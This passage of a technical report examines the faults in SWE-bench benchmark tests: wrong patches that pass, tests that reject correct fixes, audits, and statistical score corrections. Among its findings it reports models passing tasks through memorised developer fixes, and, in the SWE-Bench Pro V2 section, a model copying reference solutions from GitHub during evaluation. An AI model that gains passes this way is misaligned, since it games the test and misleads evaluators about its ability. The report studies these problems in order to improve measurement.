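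PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. All the developers' tests together had missed 215 of them. Targeting the difference between two patches seems to matter a lot. Of 133 patches that two general-purpose test generators could in principle handle, PatchDiff found differences in 56. The two generators found none, partly because both often failed to produce any tests.

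One of the patches it caught was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch stopped this mistaken error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, but the library then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, which it should have rejected.

But a patch can behave differently from the developers' fix without being wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour. For example, one patch for the plotting library Matplotlib made it possible to save a figure to a file, but the reloaded figure no longer had its drawing surface. The developers' fix kept the surface available, and the issue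 didn't specify whether a reloaded figure should have one.

Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently and confirmed errors in 22 (28.6%). Applying that rate to all 260 gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 had failed a developer test, although PatchDiff found no difference in their behavior. The combined 97 wrong patches are about 11% of the 877 accepted patches, and Wang and colleagues estimate that they inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average. If every undecided patch were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

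### New tests and a corrected log reader

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) checked many more systems, 44 on Lite and 45 on Verified. GPT-4o read each issue, the project's code and the existing tests, then added new tests at a suitable place in the test files. The software ran these tests on the developers' fix and on the accepted patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

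In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test omitted values at the same positions in x and y, while a new test omitted them only from x. One patch removed the missing values from each list separately, which left them with different lengths and caused an error.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues found gaps like this in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. The new tests rejected 28% of the patches that had passed those Lite tasks and 16% of those that had passed the Verified ones. These percentages cover only the tasks with gaps, so they are much higher than the share of all accepted patches that the new tests rejected.

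The study also found a fault in the SWE-bench software that reads test results from a text log. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next, and the software recorded the description as the name. More than half the tasks in both versions had mislabelled tests, and correcting the fault turned some passes into failures.

| Accepted patches found to be wrong | Lite | Verified |
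|---|---|---|
| With the new tests alone | 170 | 92 |
| With the corrected log reader alone | 64 | 79 |
| With both | 176 | 169 |

If the last row counts each patch once, the new tests also caught 58 of the 64 patches that the log reader caught on Lite, but only 2 of the 79 on Verified. Nearly half the corrections on Verified therefore came from reading the existing results correctly, and only the rest are evidence that the benchmark had too few tests.

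The corrections changed 18 of the 44 positions on Lite's leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on Verified's. No system on Lite moved by more than three places. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had scored 55.0% and another agent, devlo, 54.2%, but both scored 53.6% after the corrections.

### Writing wrong fixes on purpose

Yu, Cao and colleagues developed SWE-ABS, a method that uses GPT-5 to find and fix weaknesses in SWE-bench's tests. In the first stage, the model reads the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any test that depends on incidental details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Finally, it adds tests for relevant lines of code that no test has run yet.

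In the second, adversarial stage, the model deliberately writes a wrong version of the fix that still passes the original tests. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy had to recognise "NO" as a marker for missing data in any mix of upper and lower case. The model wrote a version that recognised only "NO" and "no", which passed because the tests used only those two spellings. When a wrong version also passes the first-stage tests, the model writes another test that the wrong version fails and the developers' fix passes.

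Some altered versions are still correct, so language models judge each one three times. If most judgments call a version equivalent to the developers' fix but a new test rejects it, a model loosens that test. People who labelled 100 altered versions agreed with the models on 98 of them.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 systems on Verified's leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and lowered the average score by 14.6 points. The top system, TRAE running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. On a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the average score fell by 16.5 points.

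Most of this effect came from asking GPT-5 for more tests, before any work on coverage or wrong fixes. This first batch lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests for lines that hadn't been run increased the drop to 11.3 points, and the adversarial stage increased it to 14.6. Coverage had also added little when Liu and colleagues reduced the number of tests in HumanEval+.

### The 53 tasks whose new tests were too specific

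Tests based on the developers' fix can require incidental details of that fix. When Yu, Cao and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 in which this had happened despite the loosening steps. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers' fix happened to shorten the displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test required the text to be no longer than that. The issue doesn't include a length limit, so the test would have failed a correct patch that displayed more characters.

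The researchers revised or removed these tests, and the figure of 19.78% comes from the repaired suite. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. The suite's false-failure rate could therefore be higher or lower. Measuring it would require running the new tests on patches already known to be correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues read 100 of the rejected patches, but they sorted them by type of mistake and had no category for patches that were actually correct.

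The repaired tasks still look a little suspicious because they make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, or 23%. Perhaps the developers' fixes in these tasks involve more details that agents get wrong, or some of the repaired tests are still too specific. Leaving out all 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies' figures are easier to compare as shares of all accepted patches. The shares for UTBoost and for Li and colleagues were calculated for this report from the published scores.

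| Check | Systems | Their original scores | Accepted patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, on Lite | 44 | 0–48% | About 5% |
| All the developers' tests | 3 | 53–62% | 7.8% |
| Li and colleagues' new tests | 10 | 75–79% | About 8.5% |
| PatchDiff and human judgement | 3 | 53–62% | About 11% |
| SWE-ABS | 30 | 70–79% | 19.8% |

The choice of systems probably explains little of this. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tested 29 models that had only a command line to work with, whose original scores ranged from 8% to 74%. The new tests rejected 21% to 25% of accepted patches from the six best models and 25% to 30% from the six weakest. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often, as Stroebl and colleagues found on HumanEval, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap between 5% and 20%.

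The strength of the added tests matters much more, as a direct comparison of five systems that appear in two of the studies shows. Each row below covers one system with the same original score in both studies. The third column gives the results for UTBoost's tests in the SWE-ABS study. For the fourth, Li and colleagues reran UTBoost with a newer model, GPT-5-mini.

| System | Original tests | UTBoost | UTBoost, newer model | Li and colleagues | SWE-ABS |
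|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI | 76.8% | 76.2% | 74.6% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 75.8% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

Li and colleagues' method resembles the adversarial stage of SWE-ABS. They made altered versions of the developers' fixes, and in 385 of the 500 tasks at least one altered version passed the original tests. They then had GPT-5-mini write tests to catch these versions. To avoid tests that were too specific, they rewrote the developers' code in ways that don't affect its behaviour, such as renaming variables, and discarded any test that then failed. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks.

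These tests rejected 329 patches from ten systems, while the UTBoost tests written by the same model rejected 129. Only 14 patches were on both lists, so each set of tests evidently missed most of what the other found, and neither comes close to catching every wrong patch. If all the rejections are justified, the two sets together caught 444 patches, or about 11.5% of those accepted.

The studies also define "wrong" differently. Wang and colleagues count a patch as wrong if it fails one of the developers' tests or if a person who has read the issue judges it wrong. SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it fails any of the new tests, which use the developers' fix as their oracle. One of these tests uses a database password that is a number instead of text, and it rejects 25 patches that, unlike the developers' fix, don't convert the password to text. The missing conversion could be a real bug,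 but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords. Somebody using Wang and colleagues' rules might well have called these patches undecided.

So the 19.78% is best read as the share of accepted patches that fail a stricter suite, and the share that would annoy a user could be lower. Li and colleagues' smaller number has better support because they read 66 of their 329 rejected patches and report that all 66 were invalid, although they mention one ambiguous rejection elsewhere in the paper. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses a different standard, which is whether the projects' maintainers say they would accept a patch into their code.

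### Changes of position among near-ties

Yu, Cao and colleagues report that all 30 systems changed rank under the SWE-ABS tests. The rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards, which would be 1 if the order were identical, was 0.82 (0.86 without the 53 repaired tasks). With UTBoost's tests it was 0.98.

The number of systems that changed rank isn't very informative. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, under 1%, but 24 of the 30 systems changed places. All 30 originally scored between 70.4% and 78.8%, a range of 42 tasks, and several were tied, so losing one or two patches was enough to change a system's rank.

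The scores of the 29 command-line models are much further apart. The same SWE-ABS tests rejected a similar share of their patches, but no model moved by more than three places in the ranking, and the rank correlation calculated from their scores is 0.99. The tests did narrow the gap between strong and weak models. Claude 4.5 Opus lost 16.4 points and GPT-4o lost 6.4, so Claude 4.5 Opus's lead over GPT-4o fell from 51 points to 41.

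Running the same systems again could change the order of the leaders without any new tests. The top five systems in the SWE-ABS study were originally only 2.4 points apart. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on Verified from three models and two agent designs, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

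The fall of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code from first to fifth is therefore weak evidence that four other systems are better. With the SWE-ABS tests, TRAE scored 3.2 points below the new leader, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. That gap is about one and a half standard errors by the rule of thumb applied earlier to HumanEval+. With Li and colleagues' tests, TRAE stayed one point ahead of the same system.

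Seven systems each have the same original score in both studies. Of these, an older version of TRAE from June 2025 lost the most points under both suites, 17.2 with SWE-ABS and 9.0 with Li and colleagues' tests. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro lost the least under both, 12.0 and 6.0. The older TRAE probably had more wrong patches accepted than the other six systems, since two separately built suites agree. However, both suites use the developers' fixes as their oracle, so they could share a bias against patches that solve the issue in another way.

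## Expert reviews that find tests rejecting correct programs

Adding tests can make a benchmark worse if the new tests reject correct programs. This risk is high for repository tasks, because a short issue rarely specifies every detail that the developers' tests check.

Suppose a model submits 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones:

| | Small suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted | 60 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
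| Wrong patches accepted | 10 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Measured score | 70% | 53% |
| Patches misjudged | 10 | 17 |

The larger suite catches five more wrong patches but rejects 12 correct ones, so it makes more errors overall. Its score is still closer to the true 60%, because the correct patches it rejects partly offset the wrong ones it accepts.

EvalPlus's input contracts and the repairs to 53 tasks in SWE-ABS were both meant to avoid false failures. The remaining ones can't be found from test results alone, so someone has to read the issue and decide what behavior it requires.

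### Unstated details and unstated features

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tests that require more than the task does. "Narrow" tests require a particular implementation, and "wide" tests require features missing from the task description.

The example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to show the types that programmers write in their code. The developers added a function called `get_annotation` for this, and their tests import it by name. A patch that produces correct diagrams without a function of that name fails as soon as Python tries to load the test file.

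The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, where one change fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one issue, that the function leaves out the root 0, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

Narrow tests can also require a particular value. In one Django task, a date-selection widget crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. The tests require it to return the exact string "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 submitted patches it examined for this task extended the code that already handled other invalid dates. This change stops the crash but returns the submitted values, so the tests reject it.

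Wide tests are easier to repair than narrow ones, because the benchmark's maintainers can describe the missing features or drop the tests for them. They can repair a narrow test by loosening it or adding the required name to the description, but *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) points out that supplying names can give away part of the solution. For instance, telling a model to write `get_annotation` is a strong hint about where to find the types.

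### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to model limitations.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests, and 7 had other problems.

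If the audit's judgements are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The other 362 probably include more, because a test can accept the kind of patch that o3 writes and still reject a different correct one. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, though, because the audited tasks were ones that a model often fails. A test that rejects most correct patches makes a task look hard, so choosing tasks this way also selects for faulty tests.

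The selection also makes the audit a poor way to find false passes. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so tasks with weak tests are less likely to be among the 138.

### How memorised fixes get past unfair tests

A model trained on the developers' fix can pass a test that would be unfair to anyone else. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

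OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the code that one fix had removed. These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but they don't show how often a patch passed only because the model remembered the task.

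Memorisation matters more when tests are narrow. A capable model can pass tests that accept any correct patch without having seen the fix, but if the tests require the name `edit_only`, a model that remembers it has an advantage over an equally capable one that doesn't. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of narrow tests and memorisation, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

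### Epoch AI's lower estimate

Eight months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had reached a much more favourable conclusion. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. They noted that project maintainers had accepted every fix in the benchmark and that three people had screened each task.

Brand and Denain also inspected some tasks themselves. The top five systems at the time had all failed 85 of the 500 tasks, and the pair checked 40 of these for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests. They judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. At that rate, the invalid tasks among all 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark, or about 10% if the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved.

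Chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference from OpenAI's results. With 14 invalid tasks out of 40, the rate among all the unsolved tasks could plausibly be between 22% and 50%, which is below OpenAI's 59.4%. Brand and Denain's tasks were, if anything, harder, because five systems had failed all of them.

Brand and Denain were not especially lenient either. They counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned only negative hours and the tests also checked negative minutes, a check many programmers would consider fair. The number of reviewers may be part of the explanation, since six engineers are more likely than one or two to think of a correct patch that the tests would reject. However, six engineers also have more chances to raise a doubtful objection.

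### Loosening the tests and grading the patches again

A reviewer's opinion that a test is too strict is more convincing if real patches pass once the test is loosened. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) tried this on SWE-bench Verified.

Aggarwal and Hu first asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass each task's fail-to-pass tests. The models saw the issue and the tests but not the developers' fix. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both models answered no. Aggarwal and Hu checked this method on tasks that people had already labelled. The two models flagged 65 of 67 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three of its annotators thought the tests might reject valid solutions. They also flagged 4 of 94 tasks that annotators had approved and nearly every leading system had solved.

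The models flagged 117 tasks across all of Verified, or 23%. The top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

That gap could mean just that the models were flagging hard tasks. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, changing only requirements that the issue didn't specify. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code, pass with the developers' fix and accept patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, 61% now passed.

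Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, telling Claude to remove one requirement even though the tests were fine. Only 120 of 417 patches (29%) then passed, and 96 of those came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu looked at some of the patches from these five tasks and found that most had missed a related case that the original test rightly covered.

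The 61% therefore overestimates the share of rejected patches that were correct. Some of the loosened tests are too loose. One accepts any absolute path containing `pylint`, so it would accept a patch that returned `/tmp/pylint`. The same model was also one of the two judges and rewrote the tests, so the second step isn't a fully independent check of the first.

### What this does to scores and rankings

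If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. If the patches that had already passed were also correct, the original tests would have wrongly rejected roughly 11% of the correct patches from a typical system in this group.

SWE-ABS, which added tests to catch wrong patches, lowered the average score of a similar group by 14.6 points. Loosening tests raises scores and adding tests lowers them, so correcting for only one kind of error could make a score less accurate than the original. The two changes can't simply be added together, because the stricter tests might reject many of the patches that the loosened tests accept.

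Aggarwal and Hu report that 28 of the 30 systems would change rank, by up to ten places. As with SWE-ABS, these changes are less dramatic than they sound. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found no statistically significant difference between any two of the top ten systems on Verified, where neighbours were at most 1.4 points apart. Loosening the tests raises some systems' scores by up to 5.4 points more than others', which is easily enough to reorder a group that close together. The result is weak evidence about whether strict tests could put a clearly weaker system ahead of a stronger one.

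### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and more realistic than SWE-Bench Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task comes with a list of requirements and the names of new functions, which should prevent problems like the one with `get_annotation`.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

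In one review, coding agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then read their summaries and decided that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were broken. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

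The main faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted tested requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests with low coverage, which let incomplete patches pass. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

The other 445 tasks did not get the same detailed review, and any broken tasks among them would raise the totals. However, the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Including some tasks known to be sound would have shown how often the engineers called a good task broken.

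### How a model can pass a broken task

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro at the time was 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them, even if it passed all 531 sound tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which would leave 482 sound ones and mean that the model passed at least 105 broken ones.

Low coverage explains some of these passes, since it makes a task easier. But even if the model passed every task whose main fault was low coverage, those tasks would account for only 30 of the 56 passes and 69 of the 105. That leaves at least 26 and 36 passes, respectively, on tasks that reviewers considered broken mainly for other reasons.

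Some of those may have been ordinary successes. A strict test rejects some correct patches, but a model can still pass by making the same choice as the developers, perhaps because similar code in the project suggests it. Nearly all the top systems passed the four approved tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, even though the tests required details such as an exact error message.

Memorisation may account for other passes, though OpenAI found less of it on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, saw a leading model copy reference solutions from GitHub, and it lost many of its passes when they blocked the site. The published scores don't separate passes on broken tasks by cause.

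### Repairing the instructions instead of the tests

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, released their revised version of SWE-Bench Pro in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. That makes 480 tasks, or 66%, about twice OpenAI's estimate, but the reviews of SWE-Bench Pro counted different things:

| Review | Tasks | Share of the 731 | What counted |
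|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | Faults in the tests or description that broke the task |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34.1% | The same |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two models | 258 | 35.3% | Tests that demand unstated details |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 65.7% | Any task-specific repair, or removal |

Of the 480 tasks, 247 had faults in the grading software or the environment. Many of the repairs for these faults only stopped the software from running tests unrelated to the task. Another 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions didn't state, and 34 had inadequate tests.

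Dan and colleagues kept the tests fixed, with one small exception, and changed the instructions. In a task from the security scanner vuls, a program had to list installed Mac applications even when it couldn't read their names. The tests expected "Sample" for an application in a folder called `Sample.app`, while the instructions seemed to call for the folder's full name. Every system failed the task in the original benchmark. After the instructions said to remove `.app`, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

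When a confirmed flag led to a repair, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the developers' fix wrote a solution using only the new instructions. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that at least one person could complete the task from the description alone, which is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion that the wording is clear. The tests might still reject other correct solutions.

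Repairing the instructions raised scores a lot on some tasks. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired instructions, 18 of which belonged to tasks that every system had failed before. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one system has solved each task. Removing 89 tasks and repairing the grading also raised scores, so the rise from 80.3% doesn't measure the effect of clearer instructions alone.

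### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers whether they would merge patches written by models, meaning add them to their project's code. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

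METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' passing patches. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than scores based on the tests.

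Maintainers also reject patches that work but are long-winded or ignore the project's style, so their rejection of half the passing patches does not mean that half are false passes. They even turned down a third of the human patches, which pass the tests by definition. METR lists code quality as a separate reason for rejection from failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and GPT-5's patches had noticeably more quality problems than those from Anthropic's models.

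A patch that fixes a common problem but leaves a rare case for later can be worth merging even if it isn't entirely correct. Merging also depends on a project's current standards, which may have changed since the original fix. Human developers can normally revise a patch after a review, while the models had one attempt. METR says better prompting could probably solve many of the quality problems.

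The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result may differ from the other audits because maintainers can reject a correct patch for poor style. If they turn down half of the patches that pass the tests, they may also turn down many of the correct ones that fail. With only 27 issues from three projects, the true share of issues where the tests reject a valid patch could also be as high as about 18%.

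### Where people and agents disagree

Reviewers can prove that a test is too strict by producing a patch that resolves the issue but fails the test. Proving that a test is fair is much harder, because somebody may later write a correct patch that no reviewer thought of. For example, Dan and colleagues used an agent to compare the instructions with the tests and the reference patch. It missed problems in 39 tasks, which they found only by running strong models and examining the failures.

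Human reviewers are sometimes stricter than agents and sometimes more lenient. OpenAI's engineers marked more tasks as broken than its agents did, and the two groups' fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases. In Dan and colleagues' audit, agents and other checks flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. Of those 45, 26 had been flagged because the instructions supposedly gave away the solution.

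Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models can make the same mistake. Aggarwal and Hu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their two judges reached 0.82 on tasks with clear labels but 0.61 on all of Verified, where more tasks are borderline. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), two coding agents reached 0.80 when they classified the faults in 89 command-line tasks.

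Some disagreements are about what a task should require, so reading it more carefully won't settle them. *TestJack* (2026) argues that whether a requirement is implied depends on the reader's background knowledge as well as the text. A rule that is obvious to an experienced Django developer may be one a newcomer couldn't guess.

In the blog post *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, jonathanpgabor describes asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the program that tracks changes to code. The result passed its tests but let users commit and modify files outside the repository, which is dangerous. As a user, jonathanpgabor would want a program to prevent this, but as an auditor would call a test for it too strict, because the instructions hadn't forbidden it.

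## How to measure a suite's errors and report scores with them

Measuring how often a test suite is wrong requires a sample of programs already judged by a more reliable method, such as expert review.

### Estimating the two error rates

Suppose reviewers know that 100 programs are wrong and another 100 are correct. The suite accepts 20 of the wrong programs and rejects 5 of the correct ones, so its estimated false-pass rate is 20% and its estimated false-failure rate is 5%. With so few programs, the true false-pass rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, and the true false-failure rate from 2% to 11%.

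| Wrong programs labelled | 95% interval if the suite accepts 20% of them | Highest plausible rate if it accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9–39% | 11% |
| 100 | 13–29% | 3% |
| 400 | 16–24% | 0.7% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many labels.

Reviewers often check only programs that passed, but the share of those that are wrong isn't the false-pass rate. Say a model passes 350 of 500 problems. Reviewers draw 100 of its passing programs at random and find 12 wrong, then draw 100 failing ones and find 10 correct. Scaled up to all 500 programs, that gives:

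| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 350 that pass | 308 | 42 |
| 150 that fail | 15 | 135 |
| All 500 | 323 | 177 |

The false-pass rate is 42/177, or 24%, twice the 12% that the reviewers saw among passing programs. The false-failure rate is 15/323, or about 5%.

The false-pass rate is hard to estimate for strong models because they write few wrong programs. If a model is right 95% of the time, about 10 of every 200 programs it writes are wrong, so reviewers would have to label thousands of randomly chosen programs to find a few hundred wrong ones.

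### Correcting the score

The measured-score equation, m = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, can be solved for the true score:

s = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on working out how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how to use it and give a formula for its uncertainty. In the notation used here, the standard error is

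√[ m(1 − m)/N + (1 − s)²a(1 − a)/W + s²b(1 − b)/C ] / (1 − a − b)

where N is the number of problems, W the number of labelled wrong programs and C the number of labelled correct ones.

For example, if a model scores 70% on 500 problems with the suite that accepted 20 of 100 wrong programs and rejected 5 of 100 correct ones, its corrected score is (0.70 − 0.20)/0.75, or 66.7%. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 74%. The uncorrected score has a narrower interval, 66% to 74%, but that interval is for the share of programs the suite accepts, not the share that are correct. If the reviewers had known both error rates exactly, the corrected interval would have been 61% to 72%.

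This simple interval can be unreliable, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version adjusted for small samples, which gives 59% to 75% here. That paper is about language models that grade answers, but the same mathematics applies to test suites.

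Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is optimistic as a general guide because the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and the measured score is also 30%, so the corrected score is 0% and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same grader and a measured score of 60%, the formula above requires about 640 labels, even with unlimited problems.

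With too few labels, the correction can give very imprecise or even negative rates. Edwards and colleagues apply it to an HIV survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled negatives for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

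Reviewers who have labelled a random sample of the model's own programs don't need the Rogan-Gladen formula. In the table of 500 programs, they can add up the correct ones to get 323, or 64.6%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that a method that uses the labelled sample directly has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen when the samples are large. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods become biased if the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the results being scored. Rogan-Gladen is therefore more suitable for using one model's labels to correct another model's score, as long as the suite has the same error rates on both models' programs.

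### Why one correction doesn't fit every model

A suite's error rates often differ between models. In the earlier example of two models with 100 programs each, Model A has 70 correct programs and Model B has 65. The suite accepts 10% of A's wrong programs and 40% of B's, so A scores 73% and B scores 79%.

Across both models, the suite accepted 17 of 65 wrong programs, or 26%. Correcting both scores with this pooled rate gives 63% for A and 72% for B, which widens B's false lead from 6 points to 8. Correcting each score with that model's own rate gives the right answers, 70% for A and 65% for B.

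Applying the same correction to every score can't fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from each score and divides each result by the same number, which only widens the gaps between scores.

The SWE-ABS results show that pooling error rates across systems could badly distort corrected scores on SWE-bench Verified. If the new tests are right, the original ones accepted 44% of the wrong attempts by TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, 8% of GPT-4o's and less than 3% of those by Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model that Yu, Cao and colleagues tested. The pooled rate for the top 30 systems is 36%. Correcting GPT-4o's original score of 23.2% with that rate gives −19%, while the new tests give 16.8%.

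Labelling 200 programs for each of 30 systems would take 6,000 reviews. It may be more practical to label programs only for the few systems that a decision depends on.

### Problems, programs and tests

Even a perfectly corrected score depends on which problems the benchmark contains and which programs the model happened to write. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separated these two effects by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems. For a benchmark of N problems with R runs each, the variance of the score is

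(variance between problems + variance between runs / R) / N

The variance between problems measures how much a model's chance of success differs from one problem to the next. Running the model more times on the same problems doesn't reduce this variance, because the extra runs give no information about other problems.

For the typical model, the variance between runs was about a third of the variance between problems. Even unlimited runs would narrow that model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's interval would narrow by more than 23%. Doubling the number of problems would narrow the interval by 29%. Repetition helps so little because, on average, 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. The models ran at a low temperature, and repetition would probably help more at a higher one.

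An interval that treats a model's 495 runs as independent results is about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for measuring performance on those 99 problems alone.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues calculate that repeating runs is still worthwhile once a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 extra runs, and writing a problem with good tests surely does.

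The choice of tests is a separate source of uncertainty, which can't be addressed by running the model more times or widening the interval to account for the choice of problems. If a model makes the same mistake in every run and the tests miss it, every run is wrongly counted as a pass. Zhou, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out such errors.

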